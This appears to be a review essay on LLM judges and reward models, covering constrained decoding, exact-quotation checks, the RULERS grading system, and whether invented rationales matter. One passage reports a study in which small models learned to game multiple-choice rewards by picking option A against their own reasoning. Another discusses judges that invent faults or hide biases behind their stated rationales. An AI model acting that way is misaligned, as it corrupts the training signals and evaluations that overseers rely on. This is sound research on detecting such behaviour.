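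If p(t | h) is the probability that the model gives to token t after the text h, and A(h) is the set of allowed tokens, then the new probability is

q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h) if t is in A(h), and 0 otherwise

where α(h) is the sum of p(a | h) over all the tokens a in A(h). In other words, α(h) is the share of probability that the model gave to allowed tokens before the masking.

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to PASS, 0.3 to FAIL and 0.5 to other text. If only the two labels are allowed, α is 0.5, so PASS rises to 0.4 and FAIL to 0.6. The masking adds no evidence about the answer, and FAIL remains 1.5 times as likely as PASS.

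The harm from the mask depends on what the judge would otherwise have written. If it would have written "Verdict: FAIL", the mask cleans up the format and perhaps shifts the odds of each label a little. If it would have written "The page doesn't settle this", the mask removes the best available response and the judge has to guess. A third label, CANNOT TELL, would keep that response available.

### Distortion over several tokens

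Masking has a less obvious effect when the output is longer than one token. Suppose that a judgment can start with A, which has a probability of 0.9, or B, which has 0.1. The continuations that obey the rules have a total probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Valid outputs that start with A then have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and so do those that start with B (0.1 × 0.9). A developer who let the model write freely and threw away every invalid output would get A and B equally often.

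Step-by-step masking still picks A 90% of the time. Both first tokens are allowed, so the mask leaves their probabilities alone, and it does not look ahead to see that most of what the model would write after A is invalid. The probability of a whole valid output z becomes

q(z) = p(z) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T)

where α₁ to α_T are the allowed shares at each of its T steps. Different outputs have different divisors, so their relative odds change. In this example, the divisor is 0.1 for outputs that start with A and 0.9 for those that start with B.

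*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a starker example. The rules allow strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 can continue only with 0. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model that assigns every string the same probability should write 00000 one time in 17. With masking, it picks 0 as the first digit half the time. The mask then allows only 0 for the remaining digits, so the model writes 00000 half the time.

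To remove the distortion, the decoder would need the total probability of all valid continuations at each step, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical to compute. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes a sampler whose output always follows the rules and gets closer to the correct distribution the longer the sampler runs.

A single-token verdict doesn't have this problem, because nothing comes after it, but a quotation does. Suppose the refund page contains the sentence "We give refunds for 30 days." A judge is about to invent the quotation "We give refunds for 14 days", but a mask restricts its quotations to text from the page. The mask allows "We give refunds for", which is on the page, then blocks "14" and leaves "30" as the only available number. The resulting quotation is genuine, but the judge can still go on to fault the answer for ignoring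 a 14-day limit.

### Labels, schemas and exact quotations

Restrictions on judges differ in what they rule out. The table compares three common ones using the refund example, where the correct answer is to refuse a refund on an opened game.

| Restriction | What it makes impossible | What the judge can still write |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels (PASS or FAIL) | Any written claim, true or false | FAIL, for an answer that is right |
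| A schema, such as a JSON object with a verdict and a reason | A missing, misplaced or misspelt field | {"verdict": "FAIL", "reason": "The answer states a 14-day limit."} |
| Quotations that must be exact spans of the page | An invented quotation | FAIL, because the page says "We give refunds for 30 days" |

JSON is a text format that organizes data into labelled fields so that programs can read it easily. A JSON schema mostly constrains the structure of a judgment, so the sentence in its reason field can still be false. A schema can also limit a field to certain values, which then serve as fixed labels.

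Fixed labels make a judge's verdict easier for a program to read. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) first asked judges to compare two answers and used a program to extract the verdict from their prose. When the judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program could not read about 24% of the verdicts. For the main study, Ayyagari therefore used structured output, with a verdict field that could contain only A, B or "tie".

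The labels did not make the judges consistent. Ayyagari ran every comparison ten times with the same judge, the same text and a temperature of zero, which is supposed to make a model choose its most likely token each time. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13%. The highest rate for any judge on any test was 9.7%. Most of this instability disappeared in the averages, and Gemini's ranking of the leading models stayed the same in all ten runs. But the instability can still affect a policy in training, because it receives its rewards one judgment at a time.

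Ayyagari measured changes in verdict, not invented reasons, and a judge can invent the same thing in every run. But if a judge marks the same answer PASS in one run and FAIL in the next, at least one verdict is wrong, and a reader can't tell which from the labels alone.

Fixed formats also do not make different judges equally strict. In *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five judges grade the same answers under structured-output constraints. The judges mostly agreed (an average correlation of 0.92), but their leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Each judge returns a score and a confidence for every criterion, and the benchmark multiplies the two. This lets a judge report uncertainty, but doing so can only lower a mark. Full marks with a confidence of 0.6 count as 0.6, while a score of zero stays at zero whatever the confidence.

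The choice of labels can matter too. In *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models classified film reviews as positive or negative, a task much like a pass-or-fail judgment. Masking everything except the two labels hardly changed the results, because the models already kept to them. But when the models could write only substitutes such as "good", "impressive", "bad" and "critical", although the prompt still asked for the original labels, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8% for the best model and by five to ten points for the others. A judge that can't write the label it would otherwise choose will still pick one from the list, and the output will look the same as a confident verdict.

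### Whether constraints make a model less accurate

A judge that can output only fixed labels can't invent reasons, because it can't give any. This restriction would do more harm than good if judges need to write in order to judge well, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how constraints affect a model's accuracy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. The software firm dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair.

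Nguyen and colleagues side largely with dottxt and offer a proof. Let Y* be the correct answer to a prompt x, and let R be the reasoning that the model has already written. The accuracy without masking is p(Y* | x, R). With masking, it is

p(Y* | x, R) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T)

where the αs are the allowed shares along the path to Y*. None of them can be greater than 1, so the division can't lower the accuracy. If the mask removes at least one token with positive probability along that path, accuracy rises.

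The proof is sound, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The prompt, the required format and the reasoning R are the same with and without masking.
- The constraint allows the correct answer.
- A correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

The argument depends heavily on the last assumption. In the first example above, suppose that FAIL is the correct verdict. Masking doubles its probability from 0.3 to 0.6, but also doubles the probability of the wrong verdict, PASS, from 0.2 to 0.4. The gain in accuracy comes entirely from the unreadable outputs, which counted as errors before. In training, a developer could have discarded those outputs, but a wrong PASS produces a wrong reward.

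The second example shows how weak the guarantee can be. If the valid outputs that start with B are the correct ones, masking raises their probability from 0.09 to 0.10, as the proof implies, but discarding invalid outputs and trying again would raise it to 0.50. Masking is therefore never worse than counting unreadable output as an error, but it can be much worse than retrying.

The experiments accompanying the proof cover grade-school and competition mathematics and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and format, constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones. The most consistent gains came from constraints that contained information about the answer. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then answered "aaday". A rule requiring exactly four letters changed the answer to "aady". The rule raised Llama3-8B's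 accuracy on the puzzle from 53.6% to 71.0%.

Some of the largest gains, however, came from strict scoring. When Gemma2-9B had to answer grade-school math problems in JSON, it scored 0% without masking and 86.7% with it. The unmasked score was so low because almost none of the outputs were in the required form, and even correct JSON counted as a failure if it was wrapped in code-block markers.

More useful for people who build judges is the comparison between two constrained formats. In one, the model writes its reasoning inside a JSON field. In the other, it reasons in ordinary prose and the constraint applies only to the answer at the end. The accuracy on the four-name puzzle was as follows:

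| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then a constrained answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

The format severely hurt two of the models and made little difference to the others. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt and the format it asks for, not to the masking. Whatever the cause, a small judge seems safer when it writes free prose and only its verdict is constrained, though this again lets it invent things in the prose.

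Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion about the masking itself. They tested six models on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described the required JSON, and with that same prompt plus masking. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 76.0% of the problems with the plain prompt, 70.8% with the format described, and 47.6% with masking added. Across the six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28.

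Their explanation uses the same α. Each masked step shifts the model's distribution by log(1/α), a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and these shifts add up over the output. A model that would naturally begin with "Ok" or "The" gives almost no probability to an opening brace. Forcing it to write the brace, the quotation marks and the field name makes it continue from text it would hardly ever produce, which makes its probabilities for the answer worse.

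Some of the loss may have a simpler explanation. In the example that Reddy and colleagues print, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format that has room only for the final answer. The constrained model answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, the first intermediate step. The correct answer is 14. A model that could write down the intermediate step would be less likely to stop there. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues holds the reasoning fixed, so it does not cover a constraint that prevents the reasoning. The two studies also mark answers differently. Reddy and colleagues compared the MATH500 results by correctness, so a right answer in the wrong format did not automatically count as an error.

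The two teams nevertheless make similar recommendations. In Reddy and colleagues' method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the structured output with the draft in its prompt. Compared with ordinary constrained decoding, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The average score across six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

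For a judge, the draft would be its critique and the structured output would be its verdict. The method should make the verdict follow from the critique more reliably, but that doesn't help if the critique is false. If the critique wrongly says that the refund answer states a 14-day limit, the judge will still return a well-formed FAIL. Neither team tested its method on judging, so any estimate of how much accuracy a constrained judge gains or loses is an inference from mathematics and word puzzles.

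### Genuine quotations and false conclusions

Requiring exact quotation comes closest to ruling out one kind of hallucinated judgment while still letting the judge explain its decision. To enforce this, the decoder can track every place on the page where the words quoted so far appear, and allow only the tokens that come next at those places or a closing quotation mark. For example, the judge cannot produce the invented quotation "opened games may be exchanged for cash", because "opened" is followed on the page only by "software".

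But the judge can still choose the wrong passage. Suppose it writes, "FAIL. The page says 'We give refunds for 30 days', and the customer bought the game ten days ago, so the answer is wrong to refuse." The quotation is exact and the arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is false because the next sentence on the page excludes opened software.

The judge can also end a quotation too soon. "We give no refund" is an exact span of the page, but on its own it seems to mean that the shop never gives refunds. Requiring the judge to quote whole sentences would prevent this error, but not the first one.

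A further check therefore has to establish whether the quotation supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of clinical answers with word-for-word quotations, uses a judge that labels each claim as fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. The judge should choose "contradicted" if the quotation conflicts with any point in the claim, and when unsure between two labels, it should choose the one that gives the claim less credit. This is a sensible way to catch claims that go beyond their quotations, but it would be weaker against the refund error, because the judge treats the quotation as the only evidence. A judge that sees only "We give refunds for 30 days" and a purchase made ten days ago could reasonably conclude that the customer is entitled to a refund. It would need the rest of the page to find the exception.

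Results on legal questions suggest that requiring citations to name real sources may prevent few errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 numbered citations of legal norms by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% named a norm that does not exist. Allowing only real norms would therefore have blocked about one in thirty bad citations. The choice of model mattered far more, with the share of correct citations ranging from 23.1% for the worst model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4.

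These models were answering questions rather than judging. A language model classified their citations, though a three-person legal team agreed with it on 91% of the answers they checked for wrong or invented citations. Quoting from one page in the prompt is easier than recalling a country's laws, but a judge that can't invent quotes is still likely to make the same kind of error, because it has to quote something.

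Restricting a judge to exact spans has one advantage over checking citations afterwards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that automatic citation checks matched blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. One reason was that the verifier could not distinguish a work that does not exist from one that its databases do not cover. This problem does not arise when the refund page is in the prompt, because a sentence is either on the page or not. The other reason was that a real work may not support the claim, which is also true of an exact span.

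### Compulsory evidence fields

A schema can require the judge to fill in a field such as "quotation that shows the fault". This is meant to prevent unsupported criticism, but it could also encourage it. Suppose the judge finds nothing wrong with the refund answer and would leave the field empty with a probability of 0.8. The other 0.2 is spread over various supposed faults. If the schema does not allow an empty field, the mask removes the 0.8 and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, so the judge always reports a fault.

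Force Sampling Beam Search, which OpenAI used with CriticGPT, similarly pressures the judge to report a fault, because it makes the judge start a quotation but doesn't restrict what goes in it. Requiring the quotation to match the text exactly would not remove this pressure. The judge would have to attach a real passage to a fault that doesn't exist, and the result might look more convincing than an openly unsupported complaint.

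The obvious remedy is to allow an empty list or a label such as "no fault found", as the proof-checking prompt in *AdvancedMathBench* does. Omissions need separate treatment because no passage in the answer shows what is missing. A judge that must quote the answer for every fault has to ignore omissions or quote something irrelevant. For omissions, the judge could instead quote the rubric requirement that the answer fails to meet.

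How often compulsory fields cause judges to invent content in practice is still uncertain. The calculation above applies to a judge that would have left the field empty if allowed, but real judges read the schema or the prompt and may adjust to it. RULERS is a useful case because it requires a fixed number of quotations and is also designed to discourage the judge from making them up.

### RULERS

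RULERS combines a fixed rubric, a restricted output and an automatic check of quotations. Hong and colleagues designed it to grade essays, summaries and similar texts with an existing model, without any training of the model itself. It works as follows:

1. A language model converts the written rubric into a fixed specification with a few traits, a checklist of 20 items and rules about evidence. The system stores the specification with a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text, and uses the same specification for every essay.
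2. The system numbers the sentences and paragraphs of the text to be graded.
3. The judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). It also supplies quotations, each with the number of the sentence it comes from, and returns everything in a fixed structure.
4. A program checks that each quotation occurs word for word in the sentence the judge cited.
5. The system turns the checklist marks into a score for each trait, then uses a set of human-graded examples to convert these into a final score.

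Locking the rubric prevents the judge from reinterpreting it for each essay, but it also locks in any mistakes made when the rubric was converted into a checklist. Hong and colleagues repeated this conversion three times for the argumentative essays and found an average of 0.33 checklist items per run without support in the official rubric, or one item across the three runs. That rate is small, but a criterion invented at this stage would affect every essay, and the judge could be wrong even if it applied the criterion perfectly.

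The score for a trait comes from a formula:

s = round(1 + (S − 1) · μ)

where S is the top of the scale and μ is the share of the possible checklist marks that the text earned. If a trait has five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text has earned 6 of 10 marks, so μ is 0.6. On a scale of 1 to 6, the score is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. The judge never states the score itself, so it can't announce a 4 that contradicts its own checklist. In an earlier version of the paper, Hong and colleagues also describe a cap: a trait with too few valid quotations can't receive a high score, whatever the checklist says.

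Of the 20 items for the argumentative essays, an average of 6 required a quoted sentence, 7 a paragraph, and 7 a short diagnosis of the whole text with supporting passages. This is a reasonable concession, since no single sentence shows that an essay is well organised, but the program checks only the passages and not the diagnosis.

In an example from the appendix, a student wrote an essay to persuade people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that helped people overseas after the Second World War. The judge marked the essay's overall flow as 1 and explained that it had an introduction, reasons and a conclusion but that "the progression is formulaic". It supported this with two passages, "for a few different reasons" and "In conclusion, I strongly encourage you to join". Both passed because they appear in the essay. A teacher might well agree that the progression is formulaic, but the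 program established only that the student wrote those words.

The check can also reject a real quotation that the judge miscopied, so a failed check does not prove that the judge invented the text. To show the student's spelling errors, the judge quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime", and the quotation passed because the judge kept the misspelling. If the judge had corrected the word, the program would have rejected the quotation even though the sentence was real. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching is brittle in this way.

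The prompt requires a fixed number of quotations for each trait, in this case two. Under its instructions, the judge should respond to weak evidence by lowering its confidence, not by inventing support. The judge can therefore signal doubt, but it can't supply just one quotation when only one exists. Hong and colleagues do not compare this quotation requirement with an optional one, so their results can't show whether it encourages padding.

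The last stage, calibration, corrects for judges that are systematically harsher or more lenient than people. A regression first combines the trait scores and some other signals into a single number, z. The system then finds where z falls among its own scores and returns the human score at the same position:

g(z) = F_human⁻¹(F_model(z))

Here F_model(z) is the share of the system's scores that are no higher than z, and F_human⁻¹ gives the human score with the same share of human scores at or below it. If z is higher than 80% of the system's scores, the result is the human score at the 80th percentile. In the example, the essay's trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 averaged 3.5, and calibration raised the final score to 4, the same as the human grade. The other signals included essay length, which may help predict human grades but is not evidence that an essay is good. Using it also makes the final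 score depend partly on something unrelated to the quotations.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge and gave every method the same kind of calibration with 200 human-graded examples. CheckEval, one of the methods they compared, also uses a checklist but does not verify quotations.

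| Texts graded | Direct score | CheckEval | RULERS | Standard error for RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.006 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.031 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 0.020 |
| Short texts written from data (WebNLG) | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.029 |

RULERS was clearly better on the two sets of essays. On the summaries and the short texts, its lead over CheckEval was at most about one standard error. RULERS also depended on having enough human grades. With 50 calibration examples instead of 200, its agreement on summaries fell to 0.281, well below the 0.362 the direct prompt achieved with the same 50. On the argumentative essays, it used more than three times as many tokens as the direct prompt.

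These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show what the quotations contribute. To measure that, Hong and colleagues removed the evidence stage, and agreement fell on all four sets of texts. On the argumentative essays it fell from 0.708 to 0.683, a drop of about four standard errors, which the choice of test essays is unlikely to explain. On WebNLG it fell further, from 0.614 to 0.561, but that test was much smaller and the drop was less than two standard errors. Evidence seems to help modestly. In the earlier version of the paper, removing the evidence check lowered agreement on the argumentative essays from 0.728 to 0.690, while removing calibration lowered it to 0.264.

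Even a reliable improvement in agreement would not show that the judge invented less. Having to find quotations may make a judge attend more closely to the text, which could improve its scores even if it had never invented anything. The earlier version of the paper explains the drop on the learners' essays by saying that the judge tends to hallucinate improvements in the students' writing without the evidence rule. That is plausible, but Hong and colleagues infer it from the scores and do not count such hallucinations.

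The most direct measure would be the share of quotations that failed the check. The system computes this share for every essay, but Hong and colleagues report it only for the Seagoing Cowboys essay, where all eight pieces of evidence passed. An overall rate would at least show how often the judge misquotes when nothing prevents it, and therefore how many invented quotations an exact-span rule could remove.

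None of the studies of constrained decoding counts the invented claims in a judge's rationales with and without the restriction. Nguyen and colleagues count correct answers, and Ayyagari counts changed verdicts. Reddy and colleagues come a little closer. They had a language model compare summaries produced by their method with summaries produced by ordinary constrained decoding, and it preferred theirs for faithfulness about 80% of the time. But that preference doesn't measure how many false statements either summary contains, and it comes from another language-model judge.

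## Whether an invented reason matters when the verdict is right

In the refund example, one judge passed a correct answer on the grounds that "after ten days the refund period is over", although the page allows 30 days. A developer who needed only the pass would have lost nothing by ignoring that reason. If developers can generally ignore invented reasons when the verdict is right, those who reward, check or restrict judges' reasons would do better to make the verdicts more accurate.

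Researchers rarely argue outright that an invented reason doesn't matter when the verdict is right, but they commonly work as if it didn't. Outcome-only training rewards only the verdict, and reward-model benchmarks usually measure only how often the verdict is right.

### The case for attending only to verdicts

The main argument comes from how reinforcement learning uses a judgment. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the policy writes several answers to the same request and the judge scores each one. The training signal for answer i is

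Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R stands for the scores. Suppose four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4. Their signals are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The judge's reasons do not enter the calculation. Two judges that gave every answer the same score would train the same policy, apart from chance, even if one of them had invented all its reasons. Scalar reward models give no reasons at all, and developers have long trained policies with them.

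Averaging scores can also reduce the damage from invented faults. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a constant bias b and random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging m independent scores reduces the noise to σ/√m but leaves b unchanged, so four judgments would cut noise of 2 points to 1. If the judge invents a fault in only one of four judgments, the average shifts by a quarter of the fault's effect on that score. Averaging doesn't help when the judge invents the same fault every time, and the repeated checks in *AdvancedMathBench* suggest that judges often repeat their errors.

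*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a judge can perform without any check on its reasons. The judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, writes criteria from the request alone, then analyses each answer and scores it from 0 to 10. In training, an analysis receives a higher reward the more often its score ranks the two answers in the same order as the preference data, but nothing checks whether the analysis is true. The judge averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks with one judgment per answer and 80.2% when four judgments were averaged. When it was used to train Qwen3-8B, that model's score on a creative-writing test rose from 14.4% to 42.9%, and to 48.0% when the judge's scores were averaged. Some of the gain from averaging comes from breaking ties, which are common when scores are coarse.

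In training, an invented reason matters only if writing it changes the score, or if it is a sign that the judge will give wrong scores to answers nobody has checked.

### Whether the reason causes the verdict

A judge that writes its rationale r before its verdict v can let the verdict depend on what it has written:

p(v | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(v | x, r)

Here x is the prompt, and the sum runs over all the rationales r the judge might write. If p(v | x, r) is the same for every r, the rationale doesn't affect the verdict v. Otherwise, an invented fault can turn a pass into a fail.

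In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared judges' verdicts before and after they wrote out their reasoning, taking the early verdict from the probabilities of the first token. The accuracy of the two verdicts differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. Some judges opened with one letter and then reasoned their way to the other, but on at most 5.5% of pairs.

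Three Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and when forced to, they mostly picked whichever answer came first. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the answers changed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict after the judge had written its response. Accuracy barely changed, possibly because a judge that always picks the first answer is still right about half the time. Villuri and colleagues conclude that reading the verdict before the judge writes its response misleads people who audit a judge for position bias more than people who use its verdicts.

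The effect of removing the rationale also depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give only their decision, then tested whether the scores they gave two answers separately agreed with their direct comparison of the two. On clear-cut comparisons, most judges became less consistent. On harder ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B often became much less consistent, while a few of the best, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

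Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, changed what judges could see when they decided. Two judges compared answers from three collections of human preferences, making 24,000 judgments in all. In the evidence-lock set-up, a first call listed the strengths and errors of each answer without naming a winner, and a second call chose a winner from those notes alone. The table gives the judges' agreement with human preferences.

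| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then verdict | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Criteria and exact evidence, then verdict | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Verdict from the notes alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Asking for evidence made almost no difference, but removing the answers from the second call lowered performance by four to six points. The judges apparently use details of the answers that they do not write down. Still, the notes alone were enough for most verdicts, so a false note could easily change a verdict when the second call doesn't include the answers. Some of the loss may come from splitting the task into two calls, an effect Singh did not test separately.

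Singh also had a model compare Claude's explanations with human reasons, though no human checked the model's labels. The model found unsupported claims in 2.0% of ordinary judgments and a right verdict for the wrong reason in 2.6%. These rates are far below the 26% to 44% that Wang, Wang and colleagues found, probably because they also counted critiques as failures for merely missing a human's main arguments.

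Tapwal and colleagues tried a similar lock as a remedy for bias, and it made judges much less sensitive to misleading labels on the texts. In Singh's experiment, the lock made judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. GPT-5 changed 15.9% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, up from 8.3%. Both results can be right, because notes may keep an irrelevant label out of the decision and still lose details that would have settled a close comparison.

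Sometimes a rationale omits the real cause of the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers with dates and origins and found that judges favored answers labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950). The judges also ranked answers attributed to an expert highest, followed by those attributed to an unspecified human, a language model and an unknown source. The paper's subtitle calls this bias "unacknowledged". A person who read such a rationale would not learn why the answer won.

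A judge's verdict can follow its reasoning closely or depart from it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that seldom choose the verdict "conflicting" even when their instructions allow it. It concluded that a judge that reasons first commits to a verdict in its reasoning and then copies it. Training can break this link. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), small models learned to choose option A as a shortcut in multiple-choice mathematics. Two of them reached the right number in their reasoning and then chose the wrong option, at rates of roughly 29% and 19%. These models were solving problems, not judging answers, but the Qwen team saw something similar in a judge when it rewarded only the judge's reasons.

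None of these experiments alters the rationale. A direct test would insert a false sentence, such as the claim about a 14-day limit, into a judge's unfinished rationale, let the judge continue, and count how often the verdict changes. On the present evidence, writing reasons changes few verdicts for the strongest judges and more for weaker ones.

A developer who cares only about verdicts can also improve them without the rationale. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. On a test designed so that the more polished answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges were right 45.6% of the time. A small classifier that used the same judges' activations and some human labels was right 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface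 features. The classifier gave no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric. The researchers also edited the activations of 41 judges. Starting about 58% of the way through the network's layers, these edits could change the verdict, which did not become readable until about 91%. The researchers do not claim that judges normally use the information the classifier found.

### What the prompt does to the verdict

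If only the verdict counts, prompt wording may deserve more attention than the rationale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answer in the prompt. Using low instead of medium reasoning effort affected neither the judges' accuracy nor their leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points.

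The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, or about 21 errors in 600, so these large shifts in leniency are based on few cases. The accuracy figure is also partly circular, because the "correct" label for 553 of the answers was the one that at least 90% of the judge designs had chosen. In a separate task, the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and changing only the rating scale moved the average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

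Such shifts do not always affect training. If a stricter prompt lowers the scores 8, 6, 6 and 4 to 6, 4, 4 and 2, GRPO's training signals stay the same. But with pass-or-fail verdicts, a stricter judge may fail all four answers, leaving the policy nothing to learn from them.

### Scalar and generative reward models

If writing reasons leads to better verdicts, generative reward models should be more accurate than scalar ones. An early test came from Meta, where Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, built a hybrid called Critic-RM. It writes a critique and then predicts a score from the answer and the critique together. They trained it as follows:

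1. A language model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. A filter keeps only the pairs in which the answer that people preferred has the higher average score.
3. The same model merges the critiques of an answer into better ones, or ranks them and keeps the best.
4. Training concentrates on writing critiques first and shifts towards predicting scores in the last round, because score prediction overfits if it goes on too long.

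Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language-model judges. This is good evidence that writing a critique helps, but weaker evidence that the critique has to be true. Step 2 selects critiques by score, so one with an invented fault can pass, and only the model's own judgment can catch it in step 3.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that generative models also handle unfamiliar data better than discriminative models, which include scalar ones. Newer comparisons often leave out purely scalar models. For example, the main tables in *CE-RM* and in the work by Sun, Bai and colleagues compare only judges that write text.

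Higher benchmark accuracy may not make a judge more useful in training. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap between accuracy and usefulness partly to comparing answers in pairs. Ranking eight answers this way takes 28 comparisons, while scoring them separately takes eight judgments. They also blame judges that make up new criteria for each answer and so hold answers to the same request to different standards. On RM-Bench, Qwen3-Max was right 79.8% of the time when it scored answers directly, 81.5% when it wrote criteria after seeing each answer, and 83.0% when it used one set of criteria for all of them.

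They then trained Qwen3-8B with two different judges, in groups of four answers:

| Judge | Average on five benchmarks | Policy on Arena-Hard | Policy on creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 66.5% | 14.4% |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 56.5% | 75.0% | 27.1% |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.4% | 75.7% | 42.9% |

A 21-point lead on the benchmarks corresponded to almost no lead on one test and a 16-point lead on the other. Neither cause that Hu and colleagues name involves invented reasons, so a judge that scores well on benchmarks but trains a poor policy may have no problem with its reasons.

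### Why DeepSeek's verdicts stayed the same and Qwen's improved

Two attempts to reward judges for their reasons seem to have had different effects on verdicts. DeepSeek's meta-verification improved its judge's reasons but did not change the accuracy of its scores, while Qwen's reward for giving experts' reasons raised verdict accuracy by up to nine points.

DeepSeek's judge scored proofs, while Qwen's chose between two answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that lucky successes are rare in mathematics, but this explains less than it seems to, because they studied models that were solving problems, not judging proofs. A judge of proofs has only three scores to choose from, so it too can be right by luck.

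A better explanation is that the rewards teach different things. An expert's reasons include information missing from the preference label, such as the fact that an advertisement broke its character limit, and a judge that learns to look for such things should choose better. DeepSeek's meta-verification checks only the faults the judge reports, so a judge that stops inventing faults can improve its reasons without changing its scores. DeepSeek's judge also had less room to improve, because its analyses already earned high grades, whereas Qwen's missed most of the experts' reasons.

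The measures also differ, since DeepSeek tested its judge on new proofs, while Qwen's gains came on benchmarks unlike the training data. During training, Qwen's judge earned almost the same reward for its verdicts whether or not it was also rewarded for its reasons. Both results would fit the idea that better reasons help mainly on unfamiliar material. But *EnGRICH* reran Qwen's method and found no gain, so this idea is still a conjecture.

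Sun, Bai and colleagues offer a more direct test, because they compared judgments that had all reached the right verdict. Their method, DeCert, rates a rationale on three things: whether its claims have support and follow from one another (S), whether it covers the important differences between the answers (C), and whether the supported claims are enough to justify the verdict (D). The overall quality is

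Q = (S · C · D)^(1/3)

so a rationale with no sound claims scores zero however much it covers. A claim can be no more reliable than the weakest claim it rests on. When all eight sampled judgments of a pair were right, the researchers trained the judge to prefer the one with the highest Q to the one with the lowest, provided the gap was large enough.

Adding these examples to outcome-only training raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9% and on JudgeBench from 39.1% to 42.6%, counting a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. So the reasons behind correct verdicts contain something that improves later verdicts. Some of the gain may come from the extra training examples, and Q mixes invention with omission, so the result doesn't show what effect removing inventions alone would have.

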